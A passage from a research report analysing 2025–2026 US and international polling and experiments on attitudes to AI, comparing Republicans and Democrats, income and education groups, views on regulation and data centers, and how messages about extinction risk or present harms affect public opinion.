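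Far more people express the same fear when the question uses milder wording. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. It is easier to agree that this "could" happen than that there is a "high risk" of it. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would call human control unimportant, so this result is weak evidence of what they would give up for it. It does suggest that more Republicans will listen to advocates who talk about control than to those who talk about extinction.

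People can also worry about AI without worrying about its speed, so a poll that asks only about pace can miss their objections. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and weaken their personal connections. But she expected it to keep progressing, and the pace didn't bother her.

### Support for rules

Most Republicans and most Democrats support regulating AI, almost regardless of how pollsters ask about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320, mostly the same people, in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). Navigator Research, a polling project with progressive advisers, asked 1,000 registered voters about regulation in December 2025 (Russell, Smith and Cousens, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025). Fox News, whose polls are conducted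 jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether rules should put the public interest or innovation first (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested proposals taken from bills in Congress (*On Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Poll | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
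|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Supports stricter government regulation | 80 | 61 |
| Navigator, December 2025 | Wants more regulation to limit harm to society | 63 | 59 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Puts safety ahead of innovation | 80 | 73 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Puts the public interest ahead of innovation | 83 | 77 |
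| Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | Favors a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 85 | 79 |

The parties are about 20 points apart on questions about government regulation in general, and 4 to 7 points apart on those that name a purpose or a specific proposal. Many Republicans apparently dislike the idea of regulation but like what a particular rule would do. Navigator's question, which mentioned harm to society, fits this reading, though its poll was also the earliest of these. Very few people in either party want less regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 8 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans said the government had done too much.

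These questions rarely mention drawbacks. The Maryland program described the new agency as one that would anticipate problems, define best practices, make recommendations and enforce regulation. People have little reason to object to any of that until someone proposes a tax to fund it or a company threatens to leave. Even so, at least 66 percent of Republicans supported the agency in every competitive state and district the program surveyed.

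Most Republicans also continued to support rules on AI after Trump opposed them. He spoke out against guardrails in mid-September 2026, and three weeks later 61 percent of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that they supported stricter regulation. Annenberg had found that 53 percent of Republicans said "too little" in the spring and 58 percent in the summer. There is no sign of a fall in support, and the rise could be due to chance, because the sampling error for a group of about 500 Republicans is around 6 points.

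The harder disagreement is about who should make the rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent weren't sure. Republicans preferred the federal government to the states by 47 to 15 percent, although some of the best-known Republican critics of AI have defended state laws. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when a December 2025 poll offered more choices, voters divided among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26) and Congress (24). People who want the federal government to lead do not necessarily want it to cancel state laws before it has passed any of its own.

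The polls conflict most clearly on international agreements. In the May Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet the Maryland program found that large majorities of both parties favored working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Fox gave respondents an alternative to cooperation, while the Maryland program asked them to judge a single proposal. Republicans may support the treaty only until someone such as Bannon reminds them that the country could act independently.

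### Trust in the parties

Neither party has persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that Democrats led by 51 percent to 46 in an April 2026 Fox News poll. Republicans led by 42 to 40 in a September poll of 1,503 likely voters by The New York Times and Siena University. Both leads are within the margin of error. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) points out that AI was the only issue in the Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 8 points on the cost of living and by 7 on immigration.

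The margins varied widely by age and sex. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women.

Many people in these polls picked a party only because the pollster asked them to. In December 2025, Navigator let respondents say that they trusted neither party or didn't know. A majority did so, while 23 percent chose Democrats and 25 percent chose Republicans. AP-NORC's October poll let people say they trusted both parties equally or neither. About four in ten trusted neither, nearly two in ten trusted both, and only about four in ten chose one party over the other.

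Partisans are less likely to name their own party when a poll lets them choose neither or both. When Fox News made Republicans choose one party, 84 percent named their own. When AP-NORC offered the other options, only about half of Republicans did, as did about half of Democrats. The polls were six months apart, so opinion could have changed, but Navigator has seen the same effect on another issue. After it began offering "don't trust either party" in its surveys in October 2025, trust on health care fell by 8 points for Democrats and 6 for Republicans, according to Navigator Research's *Who Do Americans Trust*.

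Trump's ratings on AI are worse than his party's. In AP-NORC's October poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst's UMass Poll, reports that 57 percent thought he had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March. Democrats have gained little from this. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who is angry about Trump's opposition to regulation, told the Associated Press that she didn't think Democrats would do a better job.

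A nonpartisan alliance could use this distrust, because voters who trust nobody on AI have no party position to defend. But the distrust also leaves room for either party to claim the issue.

### How much the issue weighs

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 73 percent for large corporations and 60 percent for illegal immigration. A month earlier, fewer than 1 percent of voters in the Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), a Spanish version of the Times' report, says the economy ranked far ahead.

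Other measures of salience give much larger numbers. Navigator lets people name several priorities for the president and Congress, and the share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 16 percent in September 2026 (Boudreau 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). Inflation was at 60 percent and health care at 38. When AP-NORC asked registered voters in October to judge possible priorities for the next Congress, about four in ten gave high priority to new laws on AI (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). In a May Fox News poll, 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

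The answers range from under 1 percent to 77 percent mainly because the questions require different trade-offs. Respondents can call AI regulation urgent without ranking it against anything else. On a list of priorities they have to weigh it against other issues, and to name AI as the most important issue they have to put it above concerns such as food prices. The low numbers are the better guide to how people choose a candidate. The higher ones may be a better guide to whether a legislator who votes for an AI bill will anger constituents, which seems unlikely on these figures.

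Of these questions, only Navigator's has data over time. The share more than doubled in nine months, during a year of news about runaway AI agents and warnings from people inside the companies. Public attention to AI could fall again if news coverage does. More people thought Trump and Republicans in Congress were focused on AI (19 percent) than thought Democrats in Congress were (13 percent), so the growing attention hadn't yet given Democrats ownership of the issue.

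### Data centers

Opinion on data centers has changed faster than opinion on AI itself. In December 2025, Navigator found people evenly divided on a data center in their own community, with 36 percent in favor and 32 percent against. Among Republicans, supporters outnumbered opponents by 15 points. By September 2026, 58 percent of all respondents and 53 percent of Republicans were against. Some of this shift happened between the spring and summer, when Annenberg found that Republican opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 39 to 54 percent, far more than sampling error can explain.

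| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Opposes new data centers in own area | 57 | 39 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Opposes new data centers in own area | 69 | 54 |
| UMass Poll, September | Opposes an AI data center in own community | 76 | 52 |
| Navigator, September | Would not support one in own community | 63 | 53 |
| Times/Siena, September | Opposes building AI data centers in the US | 75 | 47 |
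| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Supports limits on building data centers | 69 | 43 |

Since the summer, a majority of Republicans has opposed data centers nearby, but no majority of Republicans opposed building them in either of the national questions. The gap in Republican support is even larger. In the Times/Siena poll, 49 percent of Republicans supported building AI data centers in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Only 18 percent supported one in their own community in the UMass poll. Part of the difference comes from the neutral answer that UMass offered, which 30 percent of Republicans chose. The rest probably comes from people who think the country needs data centers but want them built somewhere else. World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險* (2026) breaks down the Reuters/Ipsos figures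 by party, and they show how a national limit would divide voters who might fight the same local project together.

Gallup similarly found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Politicians are further apart on data centers. Newsweek scored members of Congress on five AI topics, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On average, Republican members therefore favored projects that most of their voters didn't want nearby.

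AI safety advocates can't assume that everyone who opposes a local data center supports them. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell slightly, from 42 to 39 percent. UMass asked people to explain their views in their own words and used AI to sort the replies. Environmental and resource concerns made up 28 percent, land use and local disruption 15 percent, and general distrust of AI and its industry 13 percent. Jesse Rhodes, who co-directs the poll, concluded that opposition to data centers is not a stand-in for fear of AI.

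Opposition to data centers may be more closely connected to distrust of AI among Republicans than among Democrats. In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats who opposed data centers mentioned the environment almost twice as often as Republican opponents did, while the Republicans were more likely to say that they distrusted AI in general. The partisan gap on the environment has been growing. In September 2026, about two thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, according to an AP-NORC poll in Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. A year earlier, about half of Democrats were. A campaign against data centers that talks mainly about climate could sound like the climate campaigns that most Republicans rejected. Electricity bills are a safer topic, since Navigator found in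 December 2025 that higher utility costs were the greatest concern about data centers across party lines.

In the Times/Siena poll, 56 percent of those who opposed data centers preferred limits on building, and 38 percent wanted construction to end altogether.

### Different kinds of Republicans

Polls suggest that Trump's most loyal supporters like AI slightly more than other Republicans do, although Bannon speaks of them as natural enemies of the technology companies. In Fox News' April poll, 57 percent of Republicans who identified with MAGA had a favorable view of AI, compared with 53 percent of all Republicans and 43 percent of voters overall. UMass found that 25 percent of the strongest MAGA supporters would support a data center in their own community, compared with 18 percent of all Republicans. Loyalists may be following Trump on this. But more of the strongest MAGA supporters opposed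 a local data center (42 percent) than supported one, and half of MAGA Republicans in Navigator's September poll viewed data centers unfavorably.

Republicans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll divided almost evenly on whether AI was good (51 percent) or bad (47 percent) for society, and 57 percent said it was good for them personally. These figures don't support Tim Estes's estimate of 80 percent if he meant Republicans who dislike AI itself. His estimate is closer to the 77 percent of Republicans who told Fox News that protecting the public interest should come before innovation, a view that people who like using AI can also hold.

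Rural Americans view AI less favorably than urban Americans do. Navigator found in September that 37 percent of rural residents viewed it favorably and 55 percent unfavorably, while urban residents were almost evenly divided. Sixty-two percent of rural residents viewed data centers unfavorably. Developers plan to build most new data centers in rural areas, so many of these residents may soon live near one. Rural areas lean Republican, but the rural figures include Democrats, who are more hostile to AI than Republicans are.

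There is little evidence on how religious conservatives view AI. In Fox's April poll, Catholics viewed it more favorably than voters as a whole (52 percent were favorable), but many Catholics are liberals. Published results on AI seldom report evangelicals or young Republicans separately. A typical poll of 1,000 people might include about 60 Republicans under 30, and a figure for so small a group could be wrong by 13 points in either direction. Young people in general are among the groups most hostile to AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, and in the Times/Siena poll, almost 80 percent of voters under 30 opposed building data centers. Many of those respondents are Democrats, so we can't tell from these polls whether young Republicans share their view.

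### How wording and sponsors change the results

In Navigator's December 2025 survey, the choice of argument about data centers made a large difference. Navigator tested two replies to a case for building more of them that cited the economy, good local jobs and competition with China. People preferred the first reply to that case by 44 points. It accepted more building as long as it protected consumers and the environment and technology companies paid their fair share. The second reply, which called for slowing or stopping "rampant" construction because it drained local energy, raised costs and enriched billionaires, led by only 4 points.

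A campaigner could accurately quote the survey's 44-point result to claim that Americans overwhelmingly reject unchecked building, and a developer could accurately quote its 4-point result to claim that they are divided on slowing it. The 40-point difference isn't purely an effect of wording, because the replies also propose different policies. Opinion has since hardened, and by September most of Navigator's respondents wanted a slowdown or a halt.

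Advocates sometimes load their poll questions, but most Americans favor a careful approach to AI even without the loaded wording. A collection of polls from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, includes a question that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked in July 2024. Respondents chose between moving ahead as fast as possible and a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach. Fox News got about the same result in December 2025 without mentioning terrorists. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, 73 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought developing AI safely mattered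 more than staying ahead of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Polls by groups campaigning on a pending bill deserve more suspicion. In November 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive group lobbying against preemption, surveyed 2,257 likely voters. Its press release, *Poll* (2025), reports that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose a preemption bill. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) gives 56 and 62 percent from the same poll for what appears to be much the same demand. The more useful finding for a cross-party alliance is that 74 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Asking people to agree with a statement tends to raise agreement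 in both parties, but the seven-point gap between them is small.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, got one of the mildest results, with 42 percent of voters expecting AI to be more helpful in future and 39 percent more harmful. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 57 percent said the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34 percent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). The foundation also asked whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried people more, and respondents leaned toward economic disruption. An AI safety group looking for working-class or conservative allies has reason to take that answer seriously, even if it discounts the source.

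A sponsor's politics don't always distort a poll's results. Navigator's advisers come from progressive groups and unions, and many Democrats campaigned against data centers in 2026, but Navigator found about the same level of Republican opposition to a local data center (53 percent) as UMass (52 percent) and Annenberg (54 percent).

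## What surveys show about class: education, income, occupation and union membership

On some questions about AI, Americans differ more by income than by party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 and groups them into three tiers by family income. The questions about AI's effects covered the next 20 years, and the party figures include independents who lean toward a party.

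| Answer | Lower income (%) | Middle income (%) | Upper income (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots | 41 | 49 | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| Has heard a lot about AI | 44 | 47 | 60 | 45 | 53 |
| Expects a positive effect on society | 14 | 16 | 23 | 19 | 14 |
| Expects a negative effect on society | 40 | 42 | 33 | 37 | 43 |
| Expects a positive effect on themselves | 17 | 22 | 34 | 25 | 21 |
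| Expects a negative effect on themselves | 32 | 32 | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Not sure about the effect on themselves | 27 | 16 | 11 | 18 | 18 |

Middle-income people were as pessimistic as lower-income people, and only upper-income people were clearly more hopeful. Lower-income people differed from middle-income people mainly in being less sure. More than a quarter of them couldn't say how AI would affect them, so campaigners will often meet lower-income people without a settled opinion.

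Income is only one measure of class, and Pew's published tables don't break these answers down by education, occupation or union membership.

Surveys give even less detail by class on job loss. In June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. Pew's analysis compared age groups rather than classes, but its total implies that more than half of adults without a four-year degree expected job losses. Fewer than four in ten American adults have a degree, so even if all of them expected losses, most of the remaining adults would have to expect them too for the total to reach 71 percent.

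Evidence on union members is the weakest. Nearly all the workers in the AFL-CIO's survey wanted humans to make decisions about hiring and pay, so union members and others can't have differed much on this. But the federation was campaigning for that policy, and the question didn't mention any drawbacks. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 adults would include only about 55 members of the federation's unions, too few for a reliable figure.

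### Support for regulation in seven countries

Better-educated and richer people agree more strongly that AI needs regulation, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025 the two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, where the sample was 2,012 people.

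Survey respondents first said how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 across all seven countries and 5.40 in the United States. Respondents then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the features of invented proposals to find out which features affect people's choices. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

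The estimates below for education, income, occupation and ideology apply only to the general question of whether AI needs regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg tested ideology separately in the experiment and found that it made little difference to which proposals people chose.

| Group | Compared with | Difference on the 7-point scale | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle education | Low education | +0.500 | yes |
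| High education | Low education | +0.661 | yes |
| Middle income | Low income | +0.392 | yes |
| High income | Low income | +0.623 | yes |
| Professionals and managers | People outside the labor force | −0.084 | no |
| Skilled non-manual workers | People outside the labor force | −0.006 | no |
| Manual workers | People outside the labor force | −0.085 | no |
| Economic left | Center | +0.088 | no |
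| Economic right | Center | −0.044 | no |

Among people in the same country with the same income, kind of job and attitudes to AI, university graduates score on average about two thirds of a point higher than people who left school before the upper secondary years. This gap is slightly larger than the one between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity (0.634). A graduate with a high income would score about 1.3 points higher than an early school leaver with a low income.

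The education result is less dramatic for Americans than it looks. Lundgren and Tallberg's middle group includes people who finished high school and those with two-year degrees. In the United States, "working class" usually covers both this group and the lowest one. The middle and high groups differ by only 0.16 points, so a four-year degree made little difference once someone had finished high school. Only 7 percent of the American sample was in the lowest group. The estimates also combine all seven countries, and the American pattern could be different.

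The averages for people with little schooling may also be unreliable. Online panels reached few of them in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, so the pollster gave each one more weight, up to about 17 times the average. About 39 percent of all respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions. Careless answers pull an average toward the middle of the scale, so if people with little schooling answered carelessly more often, their support for regulation would look weaker than it was.

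Because managers and manual workers gave such similar answers, Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that fears about job losses are widely shared. But their calculation compares people who have the same education and income and see the same degree of risk in AI. If manual workers want regulation because they see AI as riskier, this method removes that difference. The result shows that the type of job adds little once these other characteristics are known, which doesn't establish that a typical warehouse worker and a typical lawyer agree.

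The study measured ideology only with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. An American who is conservative about family and religion but wants the government to reduce inequality would count as left-wing. The result is therefore compatible with the roughly 20-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on general questions about regulation.

In the experiment, making safety the aim of a proposal raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points overall and by 16.8 points among Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for control by governments rather than technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The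 groups didn't clearly differ on international rules.

Less privileged people were less likely to agree that AI requires regulation, but more likely to choose safety when forced to pick. Someone could hold both views if they want protection from AI but doubt that government will provide it. For example, a union member might favor a ban on dangerous systems but be unenthusiastic about a new federal agency.

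But the elite comparison may partly reflect differences between countries. In the Indian sample, 58 percent had high education and 48 percent had high incomes, compared with 41 and 13 percent in the American sample. India and China probably supplied a large share of the elite group, and people in those countries had the weakest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government control. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and it needs repeating among Americans alone before anyone bases a campaign on it.

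Respondents in the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference between government authorities and technology firms to make the rules for AI at work, though they preferred government for policing and warfare. Workers may see an employer's software as a matter for companies to settle, or they may not trust either side to do it. The experiment didn't offer bargaining between unions and employers as an option, so unions that favor it would need a different question to measure support for it.

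### A conflicting result from Germany

In Germany, class made almost no difference to support for legal rules on AI, but politics did. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the German government commissioned in June 2023. The survey measured education and income in three levels each. Ninety percent of respondents thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

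The researchers used a Bayesian network, a probabilistic map of which survey answers help predict others. A computer found the links, but the researchers ruled out some implausible ones, such as opinions about AI changing a person's age. They then estimated how much of the variation in support for legal rules each factor could account for. Education accounted for 0.3 percent, income for 0.6 percent, intended party vote for 13.4 percent, and views of the European Union's AI rules for 32.9 percent. Support was 94 percent among left-wing voters and 88 percent among right-wing voters.

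The two studies asked about different things. When 90 percent of people answer yes, there is little variation for class to explain, while a seven-point scale separates mild supporters from strong ones. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because education still mattered when Lundgren and Tallberg divided their respondents into supporters and everyone else. The German survey measured politics by party, which captures more than opinions on public ownership. It also took place two and a half years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

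In the German network, education was linked to interest in AI, and interest strongly predicted whether someone had heard of the European rules. Among people with no interest in AI, 93 percent hadn't heard of them, compared with 60 percent of the most interested. This may also help explain the result from the seven countries. People who have barely thought about AI may choose "neither agree nor disagree", which would lower the average for less educated groups even if none of them opposed regulation.

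### Why the most exposed people are not the most worried

In Pew's February survey, upper-income people were the most hopeful about AI, even though well-paid office workers are the most exposed to it. Language models write text and computer code, so they can take over more of a paralegal's work than a roofer's.

A likely reason is that upper-income people expect to gain. Gottfried and colleagues asked separately about AI's effects on society and on respondents' own lives. Among upper-income people, 34 percent expected AI to be good for them, but only 23 percent expected it to be good for society. The gap was much smaller among lower-income people, at 17 and 14 percent. The upper-income group was the only one in which more people expected AI to benefit them personally than to harm them. Software that can do part of an analyst's job can also help the analyst do it faster, and richer families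 are more likely to own shares in the companies that profit. A cashier whose employer installs an AI system may get neither benefit.

The German data support this explanation. The belief that AI would make everyday life easier was the strongest predictor of whether people saw AI as an opportunity or a risk. Among those who strongly agreed that it would, 68 percent saw an opportunity, compared with 15 percent of those who strongly disagreed. This is a correlation, though, and people who already like AI may be quicker to see benefits in it.

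People who expect to gain from AI also seem to want less regulation. In its February and March 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 43 percent of the people most positive about AI thought government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83 percent of the most negative. But only 4 percent of the most positive said government had done too much. A group of hopeful professionals will contain fewer supporters of strict rules than a group of worried workers, but it will also contain few active opponents.

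Familiarity with AI explains less of the difference in attitudes. In Pew's survey, 66 percent of both adults under 30 and upper-income adults used chatbots, but 48 percent of the younger group expected AI to harm society, compared with 33 percent of the upper-income group. Knowing more about AI also seems to make people surer of their opinions without making them less afraid. People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect a personal benefit than those who had heard a little (29 percent against 17), but equally likely to expect harm (31 percent).

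Using AI doesn't turn people against regulation either. In the summer of 2026, 63 percent of heavy users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who didn't use AI. Russell and colleagues found majorities for more regulation among both users and non-users in December 2025. AI use may matter more for views on data centers. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), people who used AI at least weekly were one of the few groups in favor of building them, at 54 percent. Lower-income people use AI less, so they could be somewhat more likely to oppose a local project.

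Distrust of institutions might make working-class people warier of AI, but the evidence supports only part of that explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who distrusted technology companies or their government tended to see more risk in AI, though neither kind of trust clearly affected whether they thought AI required regulation. The explanation also requires distrust to be more common in the working class, and the study doesn't report trust by class. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, so many well-off people must share that view.

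Workers who saw automation replace their own or a relative's job may also be more likely to doubt that AI will create better jobs. Age differences in Pew's June survey are weak evidence against this idea. Among Americans aged 65 and over, who lived through the decline of many factory towns, 63 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with between 72 and 74 percent of each younger group. The evidence is weak because many older people have retired and have less to fear. A proper test would ask workers whether they or their relatives had lost a job to automation, then compare the views on AI of those who had with those of similar workers who hadn't.

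### Republicans with and without degrees

The published tables don't show whether Republicans without degrees are warier of AI than Republicans with degrees, a question that matters a great deal to a possible coalition. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters is typical. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists voters with and without college degrees in one pair of columns and party supporters in others. Pew's February tables also list income and party separately.

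Separate columns can hide opposite situations. This example uses invented numbers. Two electorates each contain four groups of equal size, and the figures are the percentage of each group that worries about AI.

| Group | Electorate 1 (%) | Electorate 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans without degrees | 50 | 60 |
| Republicans with degrees | 50 | 40 |
| Democrats without degrees | 60 | 50 |
| Democrats with degrees | 60 | 70 |

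Two different electorates could produce the same poll results if party and education are reported separately. Suppose half of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats are worried about AI, as are 55 percent of people with degrees and 55 percent of people without. In the first electorate, education makes no difference within either party, and an organizer has no reason to treat working-class Republicans as a special audience. In the second, working-class Republicans worry more than working-class Democrats, and the Republicans who resist limits on AI are mostly graduates. Bannon's claim to speak for workers against a technology elite would fit the second electorate much better.

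The indirect evidence is mixed. Rural residents dislike AI more than city dwellers do, and fewer of them have degrees. But in Fox News' April poll, Republicans who identify with MAGA, a movement that claims to represent workers, liked AI slightly more than other Republicans did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of education, because rural people and MAGA supporters also differ from others in age, religion and loyalty to Trump.

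A single poll of the usual size could also easily miss a moderate difference. AIPI's sample had 339 Republicans, and 687 of its 1,007 voters had no college degree. If Republicans had degrees at the same rate as the whole sample, about 230 of them lacked a degree and about 110 had one. The two groups would have to differ by at least 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Pew could detect a smaller gap because its February sample was five times as large. It also knows its respondents' education, because it adjusted for education when comparing racial groups. With a table of Republicans and Democrats by degree, including the number of people in each group, Pew could answer the question for its existing measures of worry and expected harm. The table wouldn't show whether working-class Republicans would support a particular law, since those questions were about AI's effects, not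 the terms of a bill.

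## What experiments show about persuasion across party and class

A poll can show that people who fear AI also favor laws on it, but not whether a warning would persuade anyone else. Fear may have led them to favor the laws, or people who already distrusted technology companies may have been more willing to believe the warnings. A randomized experiment can separate these explanations because researchers choose at random who reads a message, so readers and non-readers start out alike on average in party, schooling and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

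Experiments also leave out much of what happens in politics. Participants are paid to read the message, usually hear no reply from the other side, and often answer within minutes. The effects can fade, too. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap between their warmth toward the two parties by about 11 percent, but it didn't change their views on the issue. When 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later, this effect had disappeared. The only effect that lasted was that people who had argued with a chatbot from their own party still saw that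 party as further from their own position. So seeing Bannon and Sanders on the same stage might make their followers friendlier for a while without changing their views on AI.

### Warnings of extinction and present harms

AI ethics groups have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

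Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

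The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Values below 0.05 usually count as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
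| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
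| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings of present harms fell, so the headlines don't appear to have distracted people from those harms. In Study 2, readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed significance. Critics of the safety movement could fairly cite this result, but it didn't recur in Study 3. The figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

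Job losses were among the harms that worried participants most, even after they had read about extinction. Union leaders therefore have little reason to think that safety advocates will distract members from layoffs. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that debate about long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Safety advocates could still crowd out workers' concerns in other ways, because legislative committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects most of the argument that safety warnings distract from current harms, but accepts that they could if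 they are very abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down current harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about catastrophe, not messages telling people to stop worrying about bias or layoffs.

Their main results are also averages across all participants. The samples were balanced between liberals and conservatives, but an average could hide a stronger reaction in one of those groups or among people without degrees.

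### Stories and facts for state legislators

Legislators might respond to different messages than voters do. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and whether it emphasized technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about competition between the United States and China. They counted clicks on links, as well as registrations for and attendance at a webinar for legislators in December 2021.

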